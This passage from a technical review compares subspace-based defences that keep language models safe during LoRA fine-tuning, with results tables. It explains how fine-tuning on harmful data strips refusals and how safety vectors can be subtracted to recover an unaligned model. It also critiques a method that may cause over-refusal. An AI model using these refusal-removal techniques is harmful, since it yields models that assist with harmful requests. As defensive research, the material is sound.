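Outside projection can do little harm to the task even when the subspace does not isolate safety perfectly. An update unrelated to a 32-direction subspace like SaLoRA's loses only about 0.8% of its squared size, although the harm is greater if the task needs those directions. Coverage is a more serious problem for small subspaces built from V. In Ponkshe and colleagues' first experiment, inside projection onto V's strongest 1% of directions reproduced only 1% to 13% of the rise in harmfulness, depending on the model. Unless the directions interact strongly,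 most of the damage came through the other 99%, which an outside projection that removes only the strongest 1% would leave untouched.

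## What can be done when no base checkpoint is available?

A user without a suitable base checkpoint can still compute a weight difference by comparing the aligned model with a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests, or with a version trained to be safer. Both methods have drawbacks, and the first creates a dangerous model. Gradients and activations can be computed from just the aligned weights and some safety prompts, so they are usually the better starting point.

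### When there is nothing suitable to subtract

Sometimes the developer released only the chat version, so there is no base to subtract. Subtraction also fails if the published base has a different number of layers or different matrix sizes. If the shapes match but the developer continued pretraining before the chat stage, V can be computed, but the extra pretraining can account for most of it, as in the Qwen2.5 code example.

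The problem is harder to notice when both checkpoints exist but the "aligned" one never had much safety training. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, had this problem when they used Safe LoRA as a baseline on Mistral-7B. Safe LoRA performed poorly with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model, so they switched to Zephyr-7B, which another team had trained from Mistral-7B. Even then, a judge model rated only 24% to 31% of the responses in four harm categories as safe, compared with 9% to 21% for plain Mistral-7B. They conclude that the projection works only if the aligned model is strong enough. Zephyr was not strong either, and responded safely to only 45% of AdvBench requests in their benchmark.

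Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, also warn that instruct models are not necessarily safe, citing Mistral-7B-Instruct as their example. Before any fine-tuning, 5.0% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, were unsafe, compared with 11.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 18.2% for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. This share is worth measuring before choosing a reference model.

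### Subtracting a copy that has lost its refusals

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria, 2024) introduced the best-known substitute as part of RESTA, a method for repairing fine-tuned models. RESTA does not subtract the base checkpoint, because the resulting difference, V, also encodes helpfulness.

Instead, they fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on harmful questions with compliant answers until it stops refusing, then subtract that copy from the aligned model. They had found in earlier work that this tuning removes safety but leaves helpfulness largely intact. If so, helpfulness is in both models and cancels in the subtraction.

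RESTA then adds the difference, δ, to the fine-tuned model instead of projecting anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the fine-tuned weights as the aligned weights plus a useful task change minus λδ, where λ is the unknown amount of safety lost. Adding γδ leaves

aligned weights + task change − (λ − γ)δ,

so the repair is exact if γ equals λ. They use γ = 0.5 throughout.

In the earlier example with a chat direction and a refusal direction, suppose the aligned model is at (0.9, 0.3) relative to the base. If harmful tuning removes only the refusals, the copy is at (0.9, 0), and subtracting it from the aligned model gives (0, 0.3), which lies entirely along the refusal direction. But any fine-tuning run may also move the weights in ways that have little to do with its subject. If the harmful run also adds 0.4 along a third direction, the copy is at (0.9, 0, 0.4) and the difference is (0,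 0.3, −0.4). The third direction now accounts for 64% of the difference's squared size. If the user's own training also moved the weights by 0.4 along that direction, adding the whole difference would cancel that movement.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the updates from math training and harmful training overlapped more than any other pair, which suggests that this risk is real. Results for RESTA also vary widely between papers. All the runs below used LoRA, and the last column gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely or did not refuse.

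| Tested by | Model and task | Task accuracy, LoRA → RESTA | Harmful requests, LoRA → RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 26.4% → 26.4% | 31.1% → 10.5% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 27.4% → 24.9% | 27.8% → 7.5% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, medical questions | 72.6% → 57.1% | 12.5% → 5.8% |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77.0% → 56.3% | 22.1% → 18.3% |

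In the last two rows, RESTA undoes nearly all of the fine-tuning. Before training, Llama-2 scored 55.2% on the medical questions and Qwen2.5 scored 54.6% on GSM8K. Djuhera and colleagues could not obtain the original harmful dataset, so they used two others. Llama-2 answered 38% of DirectHarm requests unsafely after training on one and 94% after training on the other. A substitute reference is therefore less standardised than a published base checkpoint, and its quality depends on choices that papers often describe only briefly.

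Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only Llama-2-7B-Chat, and they took the questions for the harmful tuning from CATQA, which also supplies the figures in the first row. But the result was similar on a separate set with different harm categories, where unsafe responses fell from 18.2% to 5.9%, averaged over five fine-tuning tasks. On a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, they fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, still well above the original model's 10.2%. The difference therefore captures something more general than English refusal phrases, but it does not transfer fully.

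### Base against substitute in Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA can also use a substitute for the base checkpoint. On Llama-2, Hsu and colleagues built one projection from Meta's base checkpoint and another from a copy of the chat model that they had fine-tuned on a few harmful samples. They applied each projection to an adapter trained only on harmful data and had GPT-4 score the responses in 11 harm categories. The scores were "extremely close", so they made the base checkpoint their default, which spares users from training a second model.

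The result shows that either reference can restore refusals after purely harmful training, but it gives little evidence on whether the base difference mixes safety with instruction following. If Safe LoRA deletes most of the adapter in this setting, as the PureBad results suggested, two very different subspaces would give the same low scores. A more useful comparison would repeat the Dialog Summary experiment with both references and report the ROUGE scores and which matrices Safe LoRA selected with each.

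The two references can also differ in rank. If the user makes the substitute with a rank-8 adapter, the difference has at most 8 output directions per matrix, whereas a base difference probably has all 4,096. A subspace this small suits outside projection, as the six directions in *LoX* do. With Safe LoRA's inside projection, an unrelated update would have a cosine of about 0.04, so Safe LoRA would project nearly every matrix and delete nearly all of the user's training.

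### Filtering the difference

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use RESTA's substitute but dispute its claim that the difference mainly reflects safety. They argue that the difference also contains a component that suppresses general ability, and they try to remove that component before adding the difference to the fine-tuned model.

LSSF builds its filter from activations. It runs 128 harmful requests with safe refusals through the aligned model, standardises each matrix's outputs, and computes an SVD, much as ActSVD does. The top r output directions form a projector P, and LSSF adds αPδ to the fine-tuned weights instead of γδ. Because δ keeps its sign, the correction moves the weights toward refusal, as in RESTA.

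LSSF chooses r separately for each matrix, using entropy instead of squared size. If pᵢ is the share of the total squared size in direction i, each direction contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy, and LSSF keeps the smallest number of directions whose contributions exceed a fraction η of the total. Suppose the shares are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. A rule that keeps 90% of the squared size would stop after one direction. That direction contributes only 22% of the entropy, so with η = 0.8 LSSF keeps three. LSSF therefore retains weaker directions that a squared-size cutoff would drop, which matters if part of the refusal signal is weak.

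In Zhou and colleagues' tests, LSSF preserved task performance better than RESTA. After LoRA training on a topic-classification task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 63% accurate and refused 12% of CATQA requests. RESTA raised refusals to 62% but cut accuracy to 25%, while LSSF raised refusals to 99% and left accuracy at 64%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy was 68% after plain LoRA, 63% with RESTA and 68% with LSSF.

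Zhou and colleagues conclude that the low-rank safety subspace is separate from general ability. But their projector uses only harmful prompts, and Wei and colleagues found that the strongest directions on such prompts also matter for ordinary tasks. A simpler explanation is that the filter shrinks the added change, and a small addition along a shared direction does less damage than deleting that direction. Comparing P with a random projector of the same rank would distinguish the two explanations. A model that refuses nearly 100% of harmful prompts could also be refusing harmless ones, which a test on harmful prompts cannot detect.

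### The hazard of keeping the copy

The copy answers harmful requests and keeps nearly all of the aligned model's ability. The name "safety vector" makes it easy to overlook that the difference δ is just as dangerous when the aligned weights are public. Anyone can subtract δ from those weights to recover the copy.

Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their study exposes a vulnerability that malicious users could exploit, and Zhou and colleagues concede that their work may have some negative effect on the safety of open models. Hashemzadeh and colleagues, whose method trains adapters on harmful data and then learns to combine them safely, warn that someone with the weights could merge those adapters into the base model. Their main safeguard is restricted release.

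A projector UUᵀ reveals much less than δ because it stores output directions without their sizes, their signs or the inputs that trigger them. A team that needs only the projector can therefore compute it in a restricted environment and then delete both the copy and δ. RESTA and LSSF, however, need δ, or at least its filtered form, for every later repair.

### Training a safer model instead

Another way to get a difference is to make the aligned model safer rather than less safe. This avoids creating a harmful model. It is also the only one of the two workarounds that helps when the released model was weakly aligned, because such a model refuses so little that removing its refusals would hardly change its safety.

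Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, build a safer reference by extrapolation. They start with two adapters for the same model, one from ordinary supervised fine-tuning (W₀) and a safer one from preference training (W_a), and compute

W_e = W_a + β(W_a − W₀).

If an entry is 1.0 in W₀ and 1.4 in W_a, β = 0.5 gives 1.6. This resembles the step in *LoX* that strengthens V's top directions, with W₀ in place of the base checkpoint. The method still needs a less safe reference, but a user can train it without harmful data. NLSR then uses the amplified model to find the neurons most important for safety and checks which layers fine-tuning changed most at those neurons. Instead of projecting the adapter, it copies the amplified model's values into the safety neurons in those layers.

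Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on sentiment classification data with between 1% and 30% harmful examples. On average, 61.1% of responses to harmful requests were unsafe with no defence, 53.1% with Safe LoRA and 22.8% with NLSR, while classification accuracy stayed at 94% to 95%. NLSR's benefit depended on how the model was first aligned. With 5% harmful examples, it lowered the unsafe share from 55.1% to 17.0% for a model aligned with KTO, a preference-training method, but only from 53.3% to 46.6% for one aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone. Yi and colleagues attribute this to weaker safety in the supervised model's neurons. Another possible reason is that the formula has nothing to amplify if the same supervised adapter serves as both W_a and W₀, because their difference is then zero.

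Djuhera and colleagues tested a safer reference more directly by building Safe LoRA's subspace for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct twice, once with the base model and once with a model tuned on 500 safety examples. That tuning had cut unsafe responses to DirectHarm from 18.2% to 6.8%. Most of the projections were identical, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences mainly affect where to set the threshold τ.

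It is unclear which models they subtracted, and the interpretation depends on this. If they subtracted the base model from the safety-tuned model, the difference still contains everything that Qwen's developer changed after pretraining. A small amount of extra tuning would barely alter it, so identical projections would be unsurprising. If they subtracted the instruct model instead, the difference contains only the extra tuning, and agreement with the base version would be remarkable. In either case, the test does not show that a safer reference isolates safety.

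The weight difference between an aligned model and a safer version of it can also contain changes that harm instruction following. Zhou and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on jailbreak examples, which raised its safety rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but cut its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only a filtered version of this difference to the original model, the safety rate was again 98% and the IFEval score was 81.9.

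A subspace built this way shows where further safety training would move the weights, but the model's existing refusals may depend on other directions. Mou and colleagues found that the same safety data can produce different geometry under different training methods, which makes this more likely.

### Starting from the aligned weights alone

Gradient and activation methods do not need a base checkpoint. The choice between them depends partly on whether the model has already lost its refusals. The refusal gradient is most useful for repairing a model that has lost them, while a projector built from activations can protect an intact model before training starts.

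Neither method can add safety that the original model lacks. If the original model complied with a harmful request, for example, GuardSpace's projector preserves that compliance. A weakly aligned model needs safety training first.

Users without safety prompts can have the model write them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) developed this idea in *GR-SAP* because developers rarely publish their alignment data. They use the chat template to make the model generate safety-related questions on chosen topics, then record its answers. They discard questions that are duplicates, off-topic, or look trivial or garbled. A guard model flags unsafe answers, which they rewrite rather than drop because they found that rewriting worked better. Finally, they mix the examples into the user's training data as 10% of the total.

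The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across five benign fine-tuning tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Generated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
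| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

Task accuracy usually fell by less than a point, although Mistral lost nine points on one task. OLMo 2 is the only one of these models with published alignment data. Training with the original data gave 0.60%, close to the 0.50% for generated data, but the model had lost so little safety that the comparison could hardly have shown a difference.

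Fang and colleagues justify the method by splitting the gap between the original and generated data into two KL divergences. The first measures the difference between the two sets of questions. The second measures the difference between the original answers and the model's own answers to the same questions. They call the second negligible because the model was trained on the original answers. This is plausible for a model that absorbed its safety training well, but less so for Mistral, where public Aegis data worked slightly better. The rewriting step also changes the answers, so the theorem doesn't describe the final dataset exactly.

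The rewriting may also teach the model to refuse too much. For example, Fang and colleagues treat it as a safety failure when Llama 3 agrees to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, though many users would consider this an ordinary writing request.

GR-SAP does not construct a subspace, but its output could serve as input to the methods that do. The questions could be used as harmful prompts for an activation projector, and the question-answer pairs could be used to compute a refusal gradient. Fang and colleagues did not test either use. The main risk is that a model may not generate questions about harms that its safety training missed.

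### Choosing by what is at hand

The first step is always to measure how often the aligned model answers harmful requests before fine-tuning. If it often does, safety training should come first, and the resulting model should serve as the aligned model. After that, the choice of method depends on what is accessible.

| What the user holds | Reasonable starting point | What to check |
|---|---|---|
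| Base and aligned weights | Use V to find the adapters that strayed furthest, or project outside its few strongest directions | That both models share the same pretraining, and that V beats a random subspace of the same size |
| Aligned weights and safety prompts | Build an activation projector before training, or recompute a safety gradient during training | That the prompts cover many kinds of harm |
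| Aligned weights only | Generate prompts and refusals with the model, then proceed as in the row above | That the refusals are reasonable and cover more than obvious harms |
| Fine-tuning access without weights | Mix safety examples into the training data | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests, before and after training |

A substitute without refusals isn't a good starting point for any of the cases in these rows, but it may be worth the risk for a team that already has secure facilities and wants to repair many fine-tuned versions of one model with the same δ.

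Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service cannot compute or apply a projector, although the company running the service can. Customers can instead mix safety examples into their training data, which is less precise but often effective. Djuhera and colleagues added 2,500 safety examples to GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut the rate of unsafe responses on DirectHarm from 28.3% to 12.5%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.4%. With only 100 safety examples, 17.8% of responses were still unsafe.

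The choice of safety dataset matters at least as much as its size. In Fang and colleagues' tests, adding BeaverTails data made Llama 3 five times as likely to give an unsafe response as it was with no safety data. Customers should therefore read a sample of the answers before uploading a public "safety" dataset, because the answers may not be refusals or even safe.

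## How do the constructions compare in side-by-side tests?

Published comparisons often report a clear winner, but they compare whole methods, and hardly any changes only the source of the subspace. The table lists what seven of these methods require. Earlier sections introduced six of them, and the seventh, from *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recomputes a subspace from safety gradients at intervals during training.

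| Method (source) | Checkpoints | Safety data | Model passes to build the subspace | Side | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA (weight difference) | Base and aligned | None | None | Output | After training |
| CSULoRA (weight difference) | Base and aligned | None | None | Both | After training |
| AsFT (weight difference) | Base and aligned | None | None | Unclear (a penalty) | Every training step |
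| SafeGrad (gradients) | Aligned | Safety examples | Forward and backward, every step | Neither (edits the whole gradient) | Every training step |
| ASCENT (gradients) | Aligned | Harmful prompts and a safety judge that supplies gradients | Forward and backward, at intervals | Both, as paired directions | During training |
| SaLoRA (activations) | Aligned | Harmful prompts with safe responses | Forward, once | Output | Fixed before training |
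| GuardSpace (activations) | Aligned | Harmful prompts | Forward, once | Input | Fixed before training |

The activation methods do their extra computation before training. For models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, GuardSpace's preparation took 17 to 24 minutes and 44 to 58 GB of GPU memory, after which training used the same resources as plain LoRA.

### CSULoRA's comparison

*CSULoRA* comes closest to a three-way comparison. It fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 examples, made up of 19,000 instruction-following examples with checkable constraints and 1,000 harmful prompts with unsafe answers. Each run used rank-16 adapters on four attention matrices per layer and a single random seed. Utility is the average of four IFEval scores. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of AdvBench requests whose responses contained none of the refusal phrases searched for.

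| Method | Source | Llama-3.2-3B utility | Llama-3.2-3B ASR | Gemma-3-4B utility | Gemma-3-4B ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | | 73.6% | 2.69% | 76.5% | 2.50% |
| Plain LoRA | | 83.0% | 60.58% | 84.4% | 48.85% |
| Safe LoRA | Weight difference | 80.9% | 62.12% | 85.1% | 4.04% |
| SPLoRA | Weight difference | 81.2% | 52.31% | 86.8% | 50.19% |
| CSULoRA | Weight difference | 79.2% | 1.73% | 85.8% | 1.35% |
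| SaLoRA | Activations | 81.6% | 40.58% | 85.0% | 54.62% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | Task gradients | 81.8% | 71.54% | 84.4% | 49.23% |
| RESTA | Difference from a harmful copy | 66.5% | 5.19% | 63.6% | 6.54% |

RESTA had a low ASR, but it left both models worse at following instructions than they were before fine-tuning, so it damaged abilities that the adapter had not supplied. The gradient row is weak evidence about safety gradients, because AlignGuard-LoRA takes its gradients from the user's task loss, and the user's data here included the unsafe answers.

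On Llama, the largest gap between subspace methods is between two that use the same weight difference V. Safe LoRA left the attack success rate at 62.12%, eight more successful attacks than plain LoRA if the test used all 520 AdvBench requests, while CSULoRA reduced it to 1.73%. CSULoRA kept only 60% of Llama's utility gain, so part of its advantage may come from making the adapter smaller. The *CSULoRA* paper does not include a run that only scales down the plain adapter, which would help test this. Ponkshe and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they kept a random half of V's directions. On Gemma, however, CSULoRA lost no utility, so any shrinkage there removed only the harmful learning.

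### Why the ranking reverses

Safe LoRA failed on Llama and nearly matched CSULoRA on Gemma. A likely cause is its threshold τ, which *CSULoRA* left at the released code's default of 0.5 for both models. Safe LoRA corrects a matrix only if the update's cosine falls below τ. If V is spread over k of the d output directions, an update unrelated to V has a cosine of about √(k/d). At τ = 0.5, Safe LoRA therefore corrects such an update if V covers less than a quarter of the directions and leaves it unchanged if V covers more. Two models on opposite sides of that cutoff would be treated differently even if their adapters had learned the same thing.

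The paper does not report how many matrices Safe LoRA corrected on each model, so this remains a conjecture. It also doesn't explain why Safe LoRA removed nearly all the harm on Gemma without losing any utility, but lost two points of utility on Llama without any gain in safety. On Gemma, the harmful learning must have been concentrated in matrices or directions that the task did not need. On Llama, Safe LoRA probably corrected some matrices, but not the ones that mattered for safety.

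SaLoRA has no threshold, so its reversal needs a different explanation. The comparison used 64 safety samples to find 32 directions, while Li and colleagues used about 300 samples in their own experiments. Those 32 directions could include the refusal signal in one model and miss it in another.

SaLoRA has mostly done poorly in independent tests when the training data contained harmful examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that with 5% harmful question-answer pairs, plain LoRA's attack success rate (ASR) was 94% to 96%, while SaLoRA's was 84% on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model. After fine-tuning on benign data, the Llama model's refusal rate was 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with plain LoRA. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned on benign data, so these results limit the scope of their claim but don't contradict it.

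### GuardSpace against AsFT and Safe LoRA

Zhang and colleagues compared GuardSpace with two weight-difference methods on five models. Each training set had 1,000 examples, 10% of them unsafe. The table gives the share of responses that a classifier flagged as unsafe, followed by GSM8K accuracy.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
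| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.4% / 13.0% | 56.0% / 23.8% | 36.0% / 23.6% | 14.4% / 26.0% | 3.6% / 28.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 4.8% / 49.0% | 30.0% / 66.4% | 10.4% / 50.4% | 7.2% / 63.4% | 3.2% / 65.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.0% / 77.2% | 50.0% / 69.8% | 6.0% / 77.0% | 4.8% / 74.2% | 2.8% / 70.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10.4% / 31.6% | 60.0% / 40.6% | 12.0% / 45.4% | 19.6% / 43.0% | 12.4% / 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.6% / 57.4% | 74.0% / 66.4% | 18.4% / 68.2% | 21.2% / 69.4% | 12.0% / 73.8% |

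AsFT was safer than Safe LoRA on the first three models and less safe on the last two, although both start from V. GuardSpace was safest on four of the five and nearly tied with Safe LoRA on Mistral. But on Gemma, adding safety examples to the training data matched GuardSpace's 2.8% and kept accuracy at 76.2%, six points higher than GuardSpace's.

Across four tasks on Llama-2 (sentiment, news topics, math and dialogue summaries), the average share of unsafe responses was 17.8% for Safe LoRA, 8.1% for AsFT and 2.7% for GuardSpace. The gap between AsFT and GuardSpace grew as the training data contained more unsafe examples. On the math task, AsFT went from 2.4% unsafe responses with no unsafe examples to 20.8% when they made up 20% of the data, while GuardSpace went from 2.8% to 2.4%.

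These differences are large, but the smaller ones in the results are noise. Almost all the scores are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests a test of 250 prompts. Plain LoRA's unsafe share on Llama-2 was 56.0% with 10% unsafe data, 34.0% with 15% and 60.0% with 20%. On the clean data, Safe LoRA's safety and accuracy scores were identical to plain LoRA's, as though the projection had done nothing. The untouched Llama-2 model's score also changed, from 2.4% in Zhang and colleagues' October 2025 preprint to 4.4% in the 2026 conference version, while the scores after fine-tuning stayed the same. GuardSpace therefore matched the untouched model in the preprint and beat it in the conference version.

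GuardSpace also did well on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers built a projector from 520 ToxiGen prompts about gender, race and religion, then tested it on 340 about disability. After fine-tuning, 0.59% of responses were unsafe, the same as before, compared with 3.82% for AsFT and 34.41% for plain LoRA. All of these prompts concern social groups and come from one collection, so the test is weak evidence for other kinds of prompts, such as requests for malware.

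Zhang and colleagues left SaLoRA, a second activation method, out of their tables because it did worse than every method they reported. Without its scores, we can't tell whether it performed poorly because of its subspace, its output-side projection or a problem with the reproduction.

### Is there an independent benchmark?

No independent benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover all three sources (weight differences, gradients and activations). *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing fine-tuning defences, demonstrates its protocol on seven tasks with 0%, 5% and 30% harmful data, and Safe LoRA is the only subspace method in that demonstration. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SaLoRA and AsFT but tests only Safe LoRA, which is simple to apply after training and takes little compute.

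The remaining comparisons come from papers that introduce a new method, and that method usually performs best. CSULoRA and GuardSpace had the best overall results in their own papers, and SafeGrad gave the best defence on all three models in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025). This can happen without any unfairness, because researchers refine their own method on particular models and data but run the competing methods with settings chosen for other conditions.

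### One threshold, many settings

Safe LoRA's τ illustrates how much those settings matter. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), which proposes a different defence, set τ to 0.6 after its own experiments. Other papers used values from 0.35 to 0.95 or fixed the number of matrices instead. The last column uses the √(k/d) rule to show how widely V must be spread for an unrelated update to pass the test.

| Test of Safe LoRA | Setting | Share of output directions V must cover |
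|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, Llama-2 | τ = 0.35 | 12% |
| *CSULoRA* | τ = 0.5 | 25% |
| *Jailbreak to Protect* | τ = 0.6 | 36% |
| Djuhera and colleagues, telecom tasks | τ = 0.65 to 0.75 | 42% to 56% |
| Hashemzadeh and colleagues | τ = 0.85 or 0.95 | 72% or 90% |
| Ao and colleagues | Ten matrices with the lowest cosines | Not applicable |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 matrices | Not applicable |

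At 0.35, Safe LoRA leaves most updates alone unless V is quite concentrated. At 0.95, it corrects nearly everything.

The effect is easiest to see in two groups' tests of Safe LoRA on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues corrected 40 of the 56 matrices that carry adapters. The unsafe share fell from 30.0% to 10.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 66.4% to 50.4%, almost to its level before training. Djuhera and colleagues searched for the best τ between 0.1 and 1.0. The unsafe share fell only from 25.3% to 22.3%, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.4%. The tests therefore suggest opposite conclusions about whether Safe LoRA protects safety and whether it preserves task performance. The two groups also used different training data and test prompts, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.

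Tuning a baseline is fairer than leaving it at its default, but it needs separate validation data, which the standard safety test sets lack. Djuhera and colleagues therefore tuned on the same prompts they used for the final scores. To check their own method, SafeMERGE, they also tuned it on 20% of the data and tested on the rest, and arrived at nearly the same threshold, about 0.7.

AsFT has a similar setting, the strength λ of its penalty. Zhang and colleagues kept it at 1, while *Jailbreak to Protect* reports that 10 worked best. A tenfold difference in λ could easily change AsFT's lead over Safe LoRA on some models and its deficit on others.

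### What else differs between the rows

The percentages of harmful data that papers report also hide large differences in the number of examples. The 5% in *CSULoRA* is 1,000 unsafe examples, while the 10% in GuardSpace's tests is 100. In Ao and colleagues' tests, SPLoRA reduced Llama-2's ASR to 6.9% with 100 harmful examples in the training data. With 1,000 harmful examples, deleting ten adapters left ASR above 50% on both models.

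The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues' classifier flagged 18.8% of GuardSpace's responses and 12.7% of AsFT's, but the attack success rate was 3.3% for GuardSpace and 13.6% for AsFT. The untouched model scored 15.2% on the first measure and 1.5% on the second, so the classifier must have flagged many responses that the other measure counted as refusals. The choice of classifier seems to matter less. Djuhera and colleagues scored their main results with two guard models, and the figures differed by at most 1.3 points.

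Different kinds of subspace also come with different interventions. ASCENT takes the gradient of a judge model's safety score and keeps its largest singular components. For each component, it measures how far the user's update moves the weights toward or away from safety. It leaves movement toward safety alone and multiplies movement away from safety by

1/(1 + λw²),

where w is the component's relative weight. With λ = 10, a component with w = 0.9 keeps 11% of its harmful movement, and one with w = 0.1 keeps 91%. Inside and outside projection have no such dependence on sign.

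Between these corrected updates, ASCENT also takes steps aimed at making the model safer. Qi and colleagues report an ASR 25.9% lower on average than that of the strongest competing method in each setting. But a method that keeps training the model to be safer should outperform one that only preserves existing safety, wherever its directions come from. Some of ASCENT's gain may also come from refreshing the subspace during training, which could equally be done with activations.

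Two experiments come closer to testing the subspace itself. In one, Zhang and colleagues replaced GuardSpace's projector with a random one and kept the rest of the method. ASR on HEx-PHI stayed close to 100% throughout training, while with the real projector it was almost zero. This supports their choice of directions, but the control result is odd. With no projector at all, ASR exceeded 20% only after about seven epochs, so the random projector was much worse than none and may simply have broken the model.

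Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) ran the other experiment, in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They chose which weights to freeze by the size of the safety-loss gradient, then fine-tuned the rest. They did this both with the ordinary weights and after rotating each matrix's input side into the directions of its activations on harmful prompts and refusals. On a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, the harm score, averaged over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, was 53.8 with nothing frozen. It fell to 34.0 with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen, 18.4 with 50% frozen, and 14.7 with 10% frozen after the rotation.

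Both versions freeze the same fraction, 10%, so the drop from 34.0 to 14.7 is good evidence that activation directions concentrate something that matters for safety. However, the experiment mixes activations with gradients, which it uses to choose what to freeze within the activation basis. It also compares that basis only with unrotated weights, so it doesn't show whether the singular directions of V or of a safety gradient would have worked as well.
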